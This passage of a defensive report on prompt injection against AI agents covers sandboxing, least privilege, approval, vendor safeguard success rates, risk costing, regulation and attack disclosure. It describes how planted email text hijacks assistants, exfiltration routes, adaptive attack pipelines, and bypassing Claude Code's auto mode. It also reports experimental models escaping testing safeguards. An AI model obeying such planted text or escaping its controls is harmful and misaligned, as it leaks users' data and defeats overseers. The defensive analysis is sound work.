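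A system that never acts on outside text will ignore real approvals as well as fake ones, and better programming cannot fully remove this drawback.

### Giving the agent fewer powers

A company can apply least privilege without special software, for example by restricting the assistant's account to the folders customer service needs and replacing general-purpose commands with narrower ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a common file search command that can also run programs. A tool that only searches would do the same job with less risk.

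David C recommends that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a customer's email, the assistant could look up that customer's orders, as the customer could on the company's website, but could not search the shared files. This would prevent most of the leaks described earlier, but it would also keep the assistant from answering any question that requires an internal document.

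Willison's warning about the lethal trifecta leads to a less restrictive rule, which allows an agent any two of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, but not all three. If the customer service assistant can use only published product information, it can read and answer strangers' emails without leaking private data, but it can't tell customers where their orders are. If it keeps its access to private files, it could draft replies for an employee to check and send. The company would then save less staff time, and its software would have to avoid loading images from the drafts.

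Removing untrusted text is the least practical option for this assistant because its job is to answer outsiders. It could make sense for a tool that searches personnel records, as long as nobody has saved an applicant's documents there.

Designers can easily break the rule by accident because they may overlook a way for data to leave the system. Salesforce's software, for example, leaked data through internet address lookups. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't help if the agent that reads strangers' emails can pass free text to the agent that can open private files, because that text can include the planted instruction.

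### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of a computer. In the sandboxes Maiti describes for the healthcare company's agents, software intercepts every request an agent's programs make to the operating system. If an attacker gets an agent to run a harmful command, the sandbox should keep the damage from spreading to other agents and machines.

The slowdown was small. Opening a network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files took roughly 20% to 40% longer, but this barely affected response times because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model.

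The design also keeps passwords and access keys out of the sandbox. When an agent needs an outside service, it sends its request to a separate program called a credential proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who controls the agent can misuse the proxy but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. The proxy can also limit how many requests the agent makes and how much data it sends.

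Network rules restrict each kind of agent to a short list of addresses. For example, an operations agent can reach Slack but not an unknown website. Engineers have to maintain these lists because large services often change their IP addresses and developers sometimes need temporary exceptions.

Sandboxes can fail because a flaw in their software lets a program escape. In the Claude Cowork and Cline cases, however, data or altered files left by a route the designers had permitted. Maiti's list has a similar weakness, since it lets development agents reach GitHub, where anyone can open an account. The company therefore has to limit both which sites the agent can reach and what it can do on each one.

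A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions an agent has been given. An assistant that is allowed to send email can send a fraudulent message even from a perfectly secure sandbox.

### Human approval and logs

A person can approve each important action before the agent takes it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this fairly practical for an email assistant on a desktop computer, where the user expects to see the message and can read it before it goes out. Approval is harder with a voice assistant. For a coding agent, frequent approval requests can remove much of the benefit of automation.

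Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, though they do not measure how often. Suppose an employee reviews 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. They would see a malicious one about every 50 working days, and by then they would be used to clicking "approve" after thousands of harmless requests.

Even a careful employee asked to approve the model's actions may miss data hidden in invisible characters. Exempting messages to colleagues would reduce the number of approval requests, but an attacker could use such a message to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert. A company could instead require approval only for a few serious actions, such as payments, and show the employee the recipient, the attachments and where the information came from.

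Logs help a company discover an attack and work out what happened. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning, unless the attacker has practised elsewhere.

A log of actions alone may show only a trusted agent making an authorised payment. If the log also includes the agent's full input, an investigator can find the email that led to the payment. But the log will then contain customers' private data, so the company has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

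### What the makers' own safeguards add

Model makers build some of these security tools into their products. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 include a probe that looks for suspicious text in tool results and a classifier that blocks harmful tool calls.

The benefit of such safeguards varies widely, so a buyer learns little from hearing only that a product has them. Anthropic tested several models in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. An early set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Results for three other Claude models were similar, at 12.0% to 13.8% without safeguards and 1.9% to 2.4% with the improved set.

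Safeguards protected Opus 4.6 much less when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. VentureBeat, drawing on Anthropic's system card, reported that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Opus 5 has the best results. Even without safeguards, the attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test fell from as much as 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on the system card. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that connects Opus 5 to its own assistant should check which safeguards it will get.

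A month later, Johann Rehberger broke similar safeguards in another product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Its auto mode, which Anthropic had recently made the default, decides which actions the agent can take without asking the user. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how Rehberger's attack got the agent to run harmful code, by his account 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent detected the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command.

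Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with limited network access, monitoring them, and denying them access to passwords and keys. Willison agrees, and he later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. Instead, it ran code that looked harmless in an environment the attacker had altered. A buyer could not have used a low success rate for prompt injection to judge the risk of this attack, but a sandbox could still have limited the damage.

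## Deciding whether to use a model in a sensitive workflow

Better models, detectors and sandboxes make a successful attack less likely or less harmful, but some risk remains, and someone in the company has to decide whether to accept it. For the customer service assistant, this means weighing the staff time it saves against the risk of leaks and fraud.

### The disagreement over adoption

David C thinks LLMs may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is intolerable. He advises designers to assume that a prompt injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is less restrictive for a model without tools, such as one that summarises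 a contract for a lawyer who will also read the contract.

Some sceptics would object to agents even if there were no attackers. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), Calvin Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls it a "really bad idea" for software to carry out an LLM's plans automatically, because the output is unpredictable. Limiting what the agent can do helps with this problem, but a detector for malicious email does not.

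Others think that robust models with several layers of protection are now good enough for much ordinary work. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) accepts that nobody can prevent such attacks in general but says developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, writes in a framework for its examiners that AI can lower costs and strengthen risk management if banks use it with adequate controls.

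The two sides disagree most about workflows in which an attack would do great damage but tests suggest that it would rarely succeed. Anyone who approves such a workflow has to trust the measured success rate, but these rates have often risen sharply once attackers adapted. The six agencies consider current evaluation methods so limited that it is nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. On the other hand, companies already accept a small chance of serious fraud when they use email.

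Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the software firm QBurst, told Business Standard that most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now. A weaker model may do less damage once an attacker controls it. In PromptArmor's test of Copilot Cowork, for example, the more capable model leaked more documents. But weaker models can be easier to hijack, so choosing one does not by itself make a workflow secure.

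### Whether a ban makes matters worse

Another argument for adoption is that a refusal may push staff towards personal chatbot accounts, which the company cannot check.

Much of the evidence on unapproved AI use comes from firms that sell products to monitor staff, but Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including putting company information into free public tools. The exact share is uncertain because people may under-report breaking rules and the university worked with KPMG, which sells advice on AI. Still, the survey is good evidence that written policies alone don't stop unapproved use.

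The evidence that bans cause unapproved use is much weaker. To show causation, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without a ban, or measure use before and after one. In the best-known case, Samsung banned public chatbots on company devices in 2023 after finding that staff had already put confidential source code into ChatGPT.

Even if bans do push staff towards unapproved tools, a company could respond by offering a chatbot with no access to its mailboxes or shared files, under a business contract that limits how the supplier keeps and uses staff's text. This would meet much of the demand. The risk of unapproved use is therefore a strong reason to offer staff some approved tool, but it only weakly supports letting an agent handle payments.

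### Five questions for the decision

The workflow map contains most of the facts needed for the decision. The company can then work through five questions, preferably with the person who would be accountable for a loss.

1. What is the worst an attacker could do with the model's powers? The company should assume that the attacker has full control and ignore, for now, how unlikely that is. The email assistant could send strangers every file its account can open. How advanced the model is matters less than what it can do. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

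2. Who can get text in front of the model? For the email assistant, the answer is anyone who knows the address. A tool that reads only what staff have written has far fewer potential attackers, but a supplier's contract in the same folder would change that.

3. Can the company undo the harm? Staff can correct a wrong entry in a database, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can take back a leaked medical record. The six agencies recommend rating each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want the system's designers or operators, and never the agent itself, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

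4. How much risk remains with the security tools in place? The best evidence is an adaptive test of the whole system. A company without such a test should assume that an attack will eventually succeed and rely on its answers to the first three questions.

5. How does the result compare with the way people do the work now? Staff also fall for phishing and send files to the wrong address, although attackers can repeat an assistant's mistakes more easily. The company should also consider ordinary software, or dropping the task. The agencies point out that getting rid of a low-value process may be less risky than automating it with an agent.

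If the worst outcome is intolerable and irreversible, a low attack success rate is not enough to justify using the model. The company should first look for a design that removes the model's ability to cause that outcome.

### The email assistant in pounds

The fourth and fifth questions are easier to answer with numbers. Suppose that the assistant faces 50 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and that a successful attack costs £2 million. Suppose also that the assistant saves £150,000 a year in staff time. All of these figures are assumptions, and a company would have to replace them with its own. The expected annual loss is

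expected loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

which comes to 50 × 0.002 × £2,000,000 = £200,000. The assistant would cost the company £50,000 a year more than it saved.

Now suppose the company removes the assistant's ability to send data out, so that it only drafts replies for an employee to check and send. An attack can still waste time or mislead the employee, so we assume each successful attack costs £20,000. Checking the drafts takes time, which reduces the benefit to £90,000. The table also shows the results if attacks succeed ten times as often.

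| Version of the assistant | Chance of success per attempt | Expected loss per year | Benefit per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends replies itself | 0.2% | £200,000 | £150,000 | −£50,000 |
| Only writes drafts | 0.2% | £2,000 | £90,000 | +£88,000 |
| Sends replies itself | 2% | £2,000,000 | £150,000 | −£1,850,000 |
| Only writes drafts | 2% | £20,000 | £90,000 | +£70,000 |

Both success rates could describe the same model, since they match Claude Opus 5's results on Gray Swan's static test, the first for one attempt and the second for up to 15. The first rate applies if a "serious attempt" means a single email, but the second is closer if it means a criminal who keeps trying. Using the second rate raises the expected loss for the assistant that sends its own replies from £200,000 to £2 million. Attackers who adapted to the assistant might succeed more often than either rate.

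The version that only writes drafts can withstand much larger errors in the assumptions. It breaks even at an attack success rate of 9%, compared with 0.15% for the version that sends its own replies. But PromptArmor's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 10.0% of the time with five attempts. If each of the 50 attackers did that well, the expected loss from attacks would be £100,000 a year, and the drafting assistant would make a net loss of £10,000 a year.

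Letting the assistant send its own replies would be the better choice only if fewer than about 0.06% of attacks succeeded, or one in 1,650. Few buyers will ever have the evidence to show this with 95% confidence, because it would take about 5,000 independent test attacks that resemble what real attackers will try, without a single success.

The company should also count its current losses. Suppose phishing and misdirected messages cost the customer service team £40,000 a year. Even if the assistant prevented all of that, the version that sends its own replies would still lose £10,000 a year at the 0.2% rate. If the assistant only drafted replies, employees would still read the mail and send the replies, so most of the £40,000 loss would probably continue.

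### Why averages mislead when a loss could be ruinous

The £200,000 annual loss is an average. At the 0.2% rate, the company has about a 90% chance of losing nothing in a given year and about a 10% chance of losing at least £2 million. Over ten years, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%.

A large bank could survive that loss and might reasonably judge the assistant by its average result, but a smaller company might go bankrupt. Suppose a company had £1 million in reserve and the assistant's benefit were £250,000 a year, or £50,000 a year on average after allowing for attacks. The company would need four years of savings before it could pay for one successful attack, and there is about a 33% chance that an attack would succeed in that time. The average includes benefits from later years, which the company wouldn't receive if an attack had bankrupted it.

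These calculations also assume that attempts are independent, but an email that works once may work again before anybody notices, so the company could suffer several losses in the same week. Criminals may also send more of these emails once they learn that one has worked. The average financial loss is also a poor guide when the harm falls on someone outside the company, such as a patient whose diagnosis becomes public.

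A company can first set the largest loss it is willing to risk and reject any design that could exceed it. It can then use averages to choose among the remaining designs. Insurance could turn a rare large loss into a regular cost, but only if the policy covers this kind of attack and its limit is high enough.

### Official advice and law in late 2026

The agencies' guidance is not legally binding. They recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, increasing an agent's access in stages, and reducing it after failures. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. The agencies also recommend human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, so they evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks.

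The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical guidance that is generally voluntary for private companies. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviews comments sent to NIST's AI centre about the security of AI agents. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security practices still matter but need adapting.

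NIST's more detailed work is still in progress. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December. A company can use it to check its list of exposures, but it is meant as a common vocabulary, not a standard to pass. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they are allowed to do. In May, *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (Washington Technology, 2026) reported that NIST also planned an AI profile for its cybersecurity framework and sets of controls for different kinds of AI system. A company writing its own rules should look for the latest versions.

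Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no maximum attack success rate. High-risk systems include tools that filter job applications, so the requirement would generally apply to the CV tools described earlier. It probably would not apply to an assistant that answers routine customer email, unless the assistant was also used to make decisions in an area the Act lists as high-risk, such as whether a person can get credit.

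These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The delay does not affect the EU's data protection law, which already requires companies to secure the personal data they handle.

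In US health care, the Department of Health and Human Services enforces the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule requires an organisation to restrict electronic patient records to authorised people and programs, log activity in the systems that hold them, and protect them in transit. Maiti points out that if an agent discloses such records to an outsider, the organisation may have to notify patients within 60 days. An attacker could therefore cause a reportable breach at a hospital just by sending an email. As of March 2026, Maiti had found no published regulatory guidance on securing autonomous agents in health care, so hospitals have to work out for themselves how the general rules apply.

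The OCC, a US banking regulator, tells its examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an AI agent's failure or misuse increase. For riskier uses, this may mean less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent testing. The OCC's supervisory framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, but covers ordinary uses such as customer service and payments. Under the framework, examiners should treat AI risks as part of existing categories, such as operational and credit risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not create supervisory expectations for banks. A bank can still use it to predict what an examiner will ask.

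### What organisations have decided

Several large and mid-sized US banks have restricted their own AI agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The banks are separating the agents from critical systems, limiting how long the agents can keep working, and blocking their access to passwords and records. They are also preparing backup plans so that work can continue if they have to shut an agent down. They were already blocking other companies' agents from operating inside customer accounts and making transactions.

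The banks tightened their controls after experimental OpenAI models escaped testing safeguards and gained access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident made banks more reluctant to adopt the newest models. The banks' stated worry was therefore that an agent might exceed its limits on its own, though most of the same restrictions would also reduce the harm from prompt injection. The Reuters report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't identify the banks, so it is better evidence of a general trend than of any particular bank's policy.

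Maiti describes a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. The company approved nine agents and added protections as it went along. Between 3 February and 9 March 2026, it moved from its first standard machine set-up for agents to two more secure versions. The company also used another AI agent to look for security faults, and fixed the four serious ones that the agent found. Maiti wanted to contain the agents without losing the abilities that made them useful.

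The company was running agents in production before these protections were complete, and the keys left in an agent's start-up file show why that was risky. The agencies advise the reverse order, giving agents more access only after the controls have been shown to work. Maiti works in the industry and designed the system, so the paper is not an independent judgment that the approval was wise.

Cline withdrew the agent that sorted its problem reports after the unauthorised release of its coding tool. The decision was easy to justify because Cline had much more to lose from a compromised release than it gained in staff time from automated sorting.

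Surveys suggest that limited use is the most common choice among larger companies. Infosys, which sells AI services, and the research firm HfS surveyed 500 companies for a report that Business Standard describes. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The survey relies on managers' accounts of their own companies, so it doesn't show whether the restrictions work.

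### When to refuse, limit or allow

A company should not use a model in a sensitive workflow if an attacker who controlled the model could ruin the company or irreversibly harm someone, and no design removes that power while keeping the tool useful. It should also refuse if an agent with dangerous powers can receive text from outsiders and neither the supplier nor the company can test the complete system with adaptive attacks. For example, a hospital should not let an agent that reads patients' emails change prescriptions on its own, however low the attack success rate in the maker's tests.

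**Limited use** is reasonable if the company can reduce the worst outcome to something it can tolerate and repair. The customer service assistant meets this condition. It could read the incoming email and the records of the customer who wrote it, then draft a reply for an employee to check and send. It would have no passwords, general file search or access to outside websites. The software should identify the customer through a login or another reliable check, because anyone can put another customer's name in an email.

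A company can allow **full use**, in which the model acts without approval for each step, if the model's worst possible action is minor or easy to reverse, the company could withstand several successful attacks at once, and staff can stop the model and carry on without it. An assistant that answers questions from published product information could meet these conditions if it cannot make promises that bind the company. Full use in a sensitive workflow would go against the six agencies' current advice. A company that chooses it anyway should record its reasons and name the person who accepts the risk.

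A pilot can help a company choose between limited and full use, but a pilot with no successful attacks is only weak evidence that the workflow is safe from them. A company that faces 50 serious attempts a year would see about 12 in a three-month pilot. If each had a 2% chance of success, there would be a 78% chance that none succeeded. The pilot is more useful for measuring how much time the assistant saves, how often employees have to correct its drafts, and whether they still read the drafts carefully after the first few weeks.

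### When to reopen the decision

A change to the model, its powers or its surroundings can make an earlier approval out of date. The company should repeat the relevant questions and tests when any of these happens:

- The supplier changes the model, its safeguards or its default settings. Even an upgrade can make attacks easier.

- Somebody gives the assistant a new tool, folder, add-on or way to send messages, or connects another system that acts on its output.

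- The company fine-tunes the model, since this may weaken the protection that its maker added.

- Researchers or criminals break a similar product, or someone shows that a protection the company relies on no longer works.

- The company's own logs show a successful attack, a near miss or a sudden increase in attempts.

- Employees approve nearly everything without reading it, so the human check no longer provides the protection that the decision assumed.

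- A law, a regulator's guidance, an insurance policy or the supplier's contract changes.

Some of these events should lead the company to switch the assistant off while it investigates. For example, if a researcher publishes an attack that works on the same assistant, waiting for the next quarterly review would leave every mailbox exposed. The company needs to decide in advance who can shut the assistant down and how staff will answer customers without it.

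A company that decides against using a model should also set a date to review the decision. Models are improving quickly, and a workflow that was too risky with last year's model may be acceptable with a new one, or with a design that gives the model fewer powers. The company should ask for new adaptive test results before reversing the decision, and check whether staff have started using unapproved tools for the same work.

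## Whether to publish the attacks

A company that tests a model properly before adopting it may find an attack that works. Suppose the testers find an email that makes the customer service assistant include another customer's order history in its reply. The company can protect itself by limiting the assistant to the records of the customer who wrote in. But other companies use the same model, and some may let it read other customers' records too. Publishing the email could help those companies find the problem or help a criminal exploit it.

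### What a company can release

Publishing an attack can mean anything from issuing a short warning to handing out software that writes new attacks.

| Release | What it contains | Who gains most | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The affected product and how to reduce the risk | Companies that use the product | A hint about where to look |
| Description | The kind of attack, the conditions it needs and how often it works | Security staff, buyers and model developers | An idea to develop |
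| Sample attacks | A few complete texts | Developers who need to reproduce the problem | Something to copy, if it still works |
| Full dataset | Thousands of texts, often with results | Researchers who train or test defences | Many texts to try on other products |
| Attack tool | Software or a model that writes new attacks | Testers who cannot write strong attacks themselves | New attacks suited to a chosen target |

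The risk usually increases towards the bottom of the table, but not always. For example, one attack text that works on a particular bank's assistant may be more dangerous than thousands that only make a model write a poem.

A description of attacks can also give an attacker much of what a tool would, because an LLM can use it to write new attacks. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, had an LLM sort successful attacks from a public contest into 12 kinds of technique. They then used the list, together with a detailed prompt, to generate 500 new attacks. Ninety of these worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. The list might have been less useful without the prompt.

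### What defenders gain

Publishing an attack helps people who can act on the warning. A company whose assistant can open every mailbox could remove that access the same day. But customers of Microsoft's Copilot could have done little about EchoLeak except switch the product off, because only Microsoft could fix it.

Publication can also make a slow supplier act. Cline took weeks to respond to a researcher's private report but removed the vulnerable agent almost as soon as the report became public. However, the publicity may have helped whoever later used the publishing token that Cline had failed to delete.

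Research on ordinary software also links public disclosure to faster patches. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Their result doesn't cover the harm that attackers do before customers receive the patch.

Published attacks also let outsiders check a maker's claims. Microsoft ran the contest behind LLMail-Inject in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, producing a large public collection of attacks for this purpose. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user had not requested. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another email. The organisers explained how the defences worked but did not show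 participants the assistant's answers. No real customer was at risk, because the mailbox was invented.

The contest offered $16,000 in prizes, and 839 people made 461,640 attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues released all 208,095 distinct texts, along with the results, the contest software and details of the defences. About 29,000 of the texts made the assistant use its email tool, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. Only about one text in 70 was a complete success, so the collection is less useful to a criminal than its size suggests. But the results identify those texts, so a criminal would not have to search for them.

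The researchers later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with less than 5% on earlier static benchmarks. The rate was 47% for GPT-5 mini and 58% for GPT-4o. Contestants had not adapted their emails to any of these models. A buyer could have used this public collection, without writing any attacks, to learn that Meta-SecAlign's earlier scores were too favourable.

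Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* lists wider awareness of indirect injection as another aim of the contest. The company also used successful attacks from the first round to build a blocklist for the second, designed to catch paraphrases as well as exact copies. Contestants still came up with about 3,700 distinct attacks in the second round, so a list of known attacks was not enough to stop new ones.

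SecPO provides the best measurement of how much published attacks can improve training. Chen and colleagues released the attacks their search found, and training on them also improved SecOPD, the other retraining method they tried. The comparison was fair because SecOPD's original examples and the released ones differed only in the planted attacks.

Training on the released examples cut attack success rates by factors of 2.5 to 22.5, with no noticeable loss of ordinary ability. The largest factor was for PISmith, whose success rate fell from 9.0% to 0.4%. The smallest was for genetic search, but its success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points, which was arguably more useful. Three of the SecPO researchers also worked on SecOPD, so a test by another team would be stronger evidence that any developer could get the same benefit.

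The attacks in this training set are also fairly safe to publish. Their goals come from a collection of everyday tasks, such as finding an anagram of a word. The search that produced them targeted a small open model, not a company's product. A criminal could still copy their style and substitute a harmful goal, but would then have to test whether the new attack worked.

### What attackers gain

Researchers who find a software flaw often wait for a fix before they publish it, because the attack then stops working on every updated copy. Many prompt injections may have no complete fix. A developer can train a model to resist the reported attack, but a reworded version may still succeed. A researcher who waited for a complete fix might therefore never publish.

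Older models also stay in use after their makers release better ones. OpenAI took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on models it had set aside for testing. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. The company's paper prints several attacks that worked on an older model but failed against GPT-5.6. These pose little danger to customers who have upgraded, but more to a company still using the older model. Open models are even harder to protect, because nobody can recall or update copies people have already downloaded.

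An attack may also work on models and products that the researcher never tested. The emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked well on models from OpenAI and Google. Attacks from Microsoft's contest also worked on other kinds of tasks when researchers changed the agent's set-up or reworded the text. These attacks succeeded 37% of the time on simple coding tasks and 28% to 45% on file-management tasks.

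Some attacks carry over to other models much less well. In an early training run, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many were specific to the model they were written for. A company that finds an attack therefore can't assume that the attack threatens everyone, or that it threatens only one supplier's customers.

With a public attack tool, an attacker relies less on attacks transferring from one model to another, because the tool can generate attacks for the target model. SecPO's test pipeline is the clearest example. A full run costs less than $200, which a university group or a small company can afford, but also a criminal.

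The criminal would still need a target that the pipeline could attack repeatedly and a way to tell which attempts came close. For the customer service assistant, this would mean building an imitation with similar tools and instructions, then hoping that the attack worked on the real one. This obstacle is not a reliable defence, because OpenAI did something similar when GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine before attacking the real one.

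Developers can use SecPO's saved attacks without the pipeline, so the measured benefit of the training set does not justify releasing the pipeline. Releasing it would let more people run adaptive tests, which is a substantial benefit because a company that can run only static tests may mistake a weak model for a secure one. But this benefit is harder to measure than the effect of the training data, and the pipeline would help attackers more than the saved attacks do.

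### Whether withholding attacks works

Nasr and colleagues did not release the code for the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which broke most of the 12 defences they tested. About a year later, Chen and colleagues published their own version of the main attack on agents. The paper's description was evidently enough for a skilled team to rebuild the method.

However, this team had unusually good help. Chawin Sitawarin worked on both papers, and an author of the original confirmed that the new version was faithful, so the case doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could have done the same. Withholding the code probably kept the method from less skilled attackers for a while, but we can't tell how many people rebuilt it privately.

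Secrecy can also fail because someone else makes the same discovery. OpenAI found that GPT-Red could fool models with text that imitated the models' own reasoning. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same kind of attack, so either group could have published it even if the other had kept it secret.

Model makers can also withhold help with attacks. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mercury models refused to help construct prompt injections, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not refuse. They argue that such refusals could give defenders an advantage, because if criminals had to rely on weaker models while approved defenders could use the strongest ones, defenders could train their models on better attacks than criminals could write.

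The argument depends on how much a stronger model helps the attacker. PISmith's attacking model was trained from a Qwen model with only four billion weights, and it nearly always succeeded against Meta-SecAlign. Leading models refusing to help would not have prevented those attacks. Attackers trained from the same small model rarely succeeded against SecPO's models, so access to the strongest models may matter more as defences improve.

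For now, the advantage looks small. SecPO's inexpensive pipeline judges its attacks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models that don't refuse. Refusals can also obstruct honest testers. A leading model may refuse a hospital employee who asks for realistic test emails, while a criminal uses a different model. Chen and colleagues' proposal would therefore need to give small organisations, not only large laboratories, a quick way to get authorised access.

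### What researchers and companies have chosen

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues presented GCG, a search method, as a way to jailbreak models. Several later studies used it to test retrained models. Using the weights of open models, the team found strings of characters that also worked on ChatGPT and other closed products. They told the companies behind those products before publishing, then released the code. The companies could block the strings printed in the paper, but anyone with the code could search for new ones.

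Defenders made good use of this release, including in work on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. We don't know how many criminals used the code. Chen and colleagues point out that a filter can easily catch the unreadable strings such methods produce, which probably limits the methods' value against a well-protected product.

Andy Zou, who led that work, was also lead author of a paper on a later contest in indirect prompt injection. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, the organisers have not released the attacks from that contest. Another team released only the attacks it described as lower-quality. Publishing attacks can help criminals, and a public collection such as LLMail-Inject also becomes less useful as a test once developers train on it.

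OpenAI released a set of training tasks without the attacks. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes tasks in which a trusted message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and an untrusted message tries to get the model to break it. Each released task includes the rule and a short program that checks the model's answer, with a blank for the attack. During training, a second LLM, which had no safety restrictions, filled in the blank and adapted its attacks to the model being trained.

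Inside OpenAI, retraining GPT-5-Mini cut the success rate of people who could revise their attacks from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%. Outsiders who download the tasks have to supply their own attacker, so they may benefit less. Chen and colleagues describe the release as incomplete.

Tasks published without the attacks can still help an attacker. Guo and colleagues used the same tasks to train an attacker model by reversing the scoring, so that the model earned a reward whenever its text made the retrained GPT-5-Mini break a rule. Its success rate gradually rose. A criminal would need computing power and skill to repeat this, but a company that releases tasks without the attacks should not assume that only defenders can use them.

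OpenAI keeps GPT-Red itself private. It says this prevents criminals from using the harmful abilities it trained into the model, while its products still benefit from the training. However, this also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

OpenAI has been more willing to describe what its attackers find. For its Atlas browser, it discovered a new class of attacks through internal testing, shipped a retrained model and stronger safeguards, and then wrote about them. It described the attack on the vending machine earlier, after disclosing the flaws but while the new safeguards were still being tested. This risk was reasonable for a machine in OpenAI's own office, where the worst result was a few cheap purchases and a cancelled order, but it would not have been reasonable for a hospital's patient records.

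### Where the comparison with software fails

Software researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the maker and publish it after an agreed time for fixing it. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Both practices work best when one maker can fix a specific flaw and everyone can tell when it is fixed.

Many of the leaks described earlier involved this kind of mistake, because the data left through a route that engineers could close. The usual practice of publishing only after a repair makes sense for this part of an attack.

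When an attack uses text to steer the model, the maker may reduce its success rate from 30% to 3% without ever fully fixing the problem. The researcher and the maker would have to agree in advance how much improvement is enough, and test for it with new attacks as well as the one in the report. Otherwise the maker could train the model to recognise a single email and declare the problem solved.

One attack may also affect many companies. A flaw in one model could be present in dozens of products built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When many conventional programs share a faulty library, they can use the same patch because they contain the same code, but rival AI makers would each have to retrain their own models.

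The reporting systems are poorly suited to such cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, including the bounty programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. Google's programme for AI flaws defined four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three. The researchers found little evidence that AI makers share reports with competitors, even when their models may have the same weakness.

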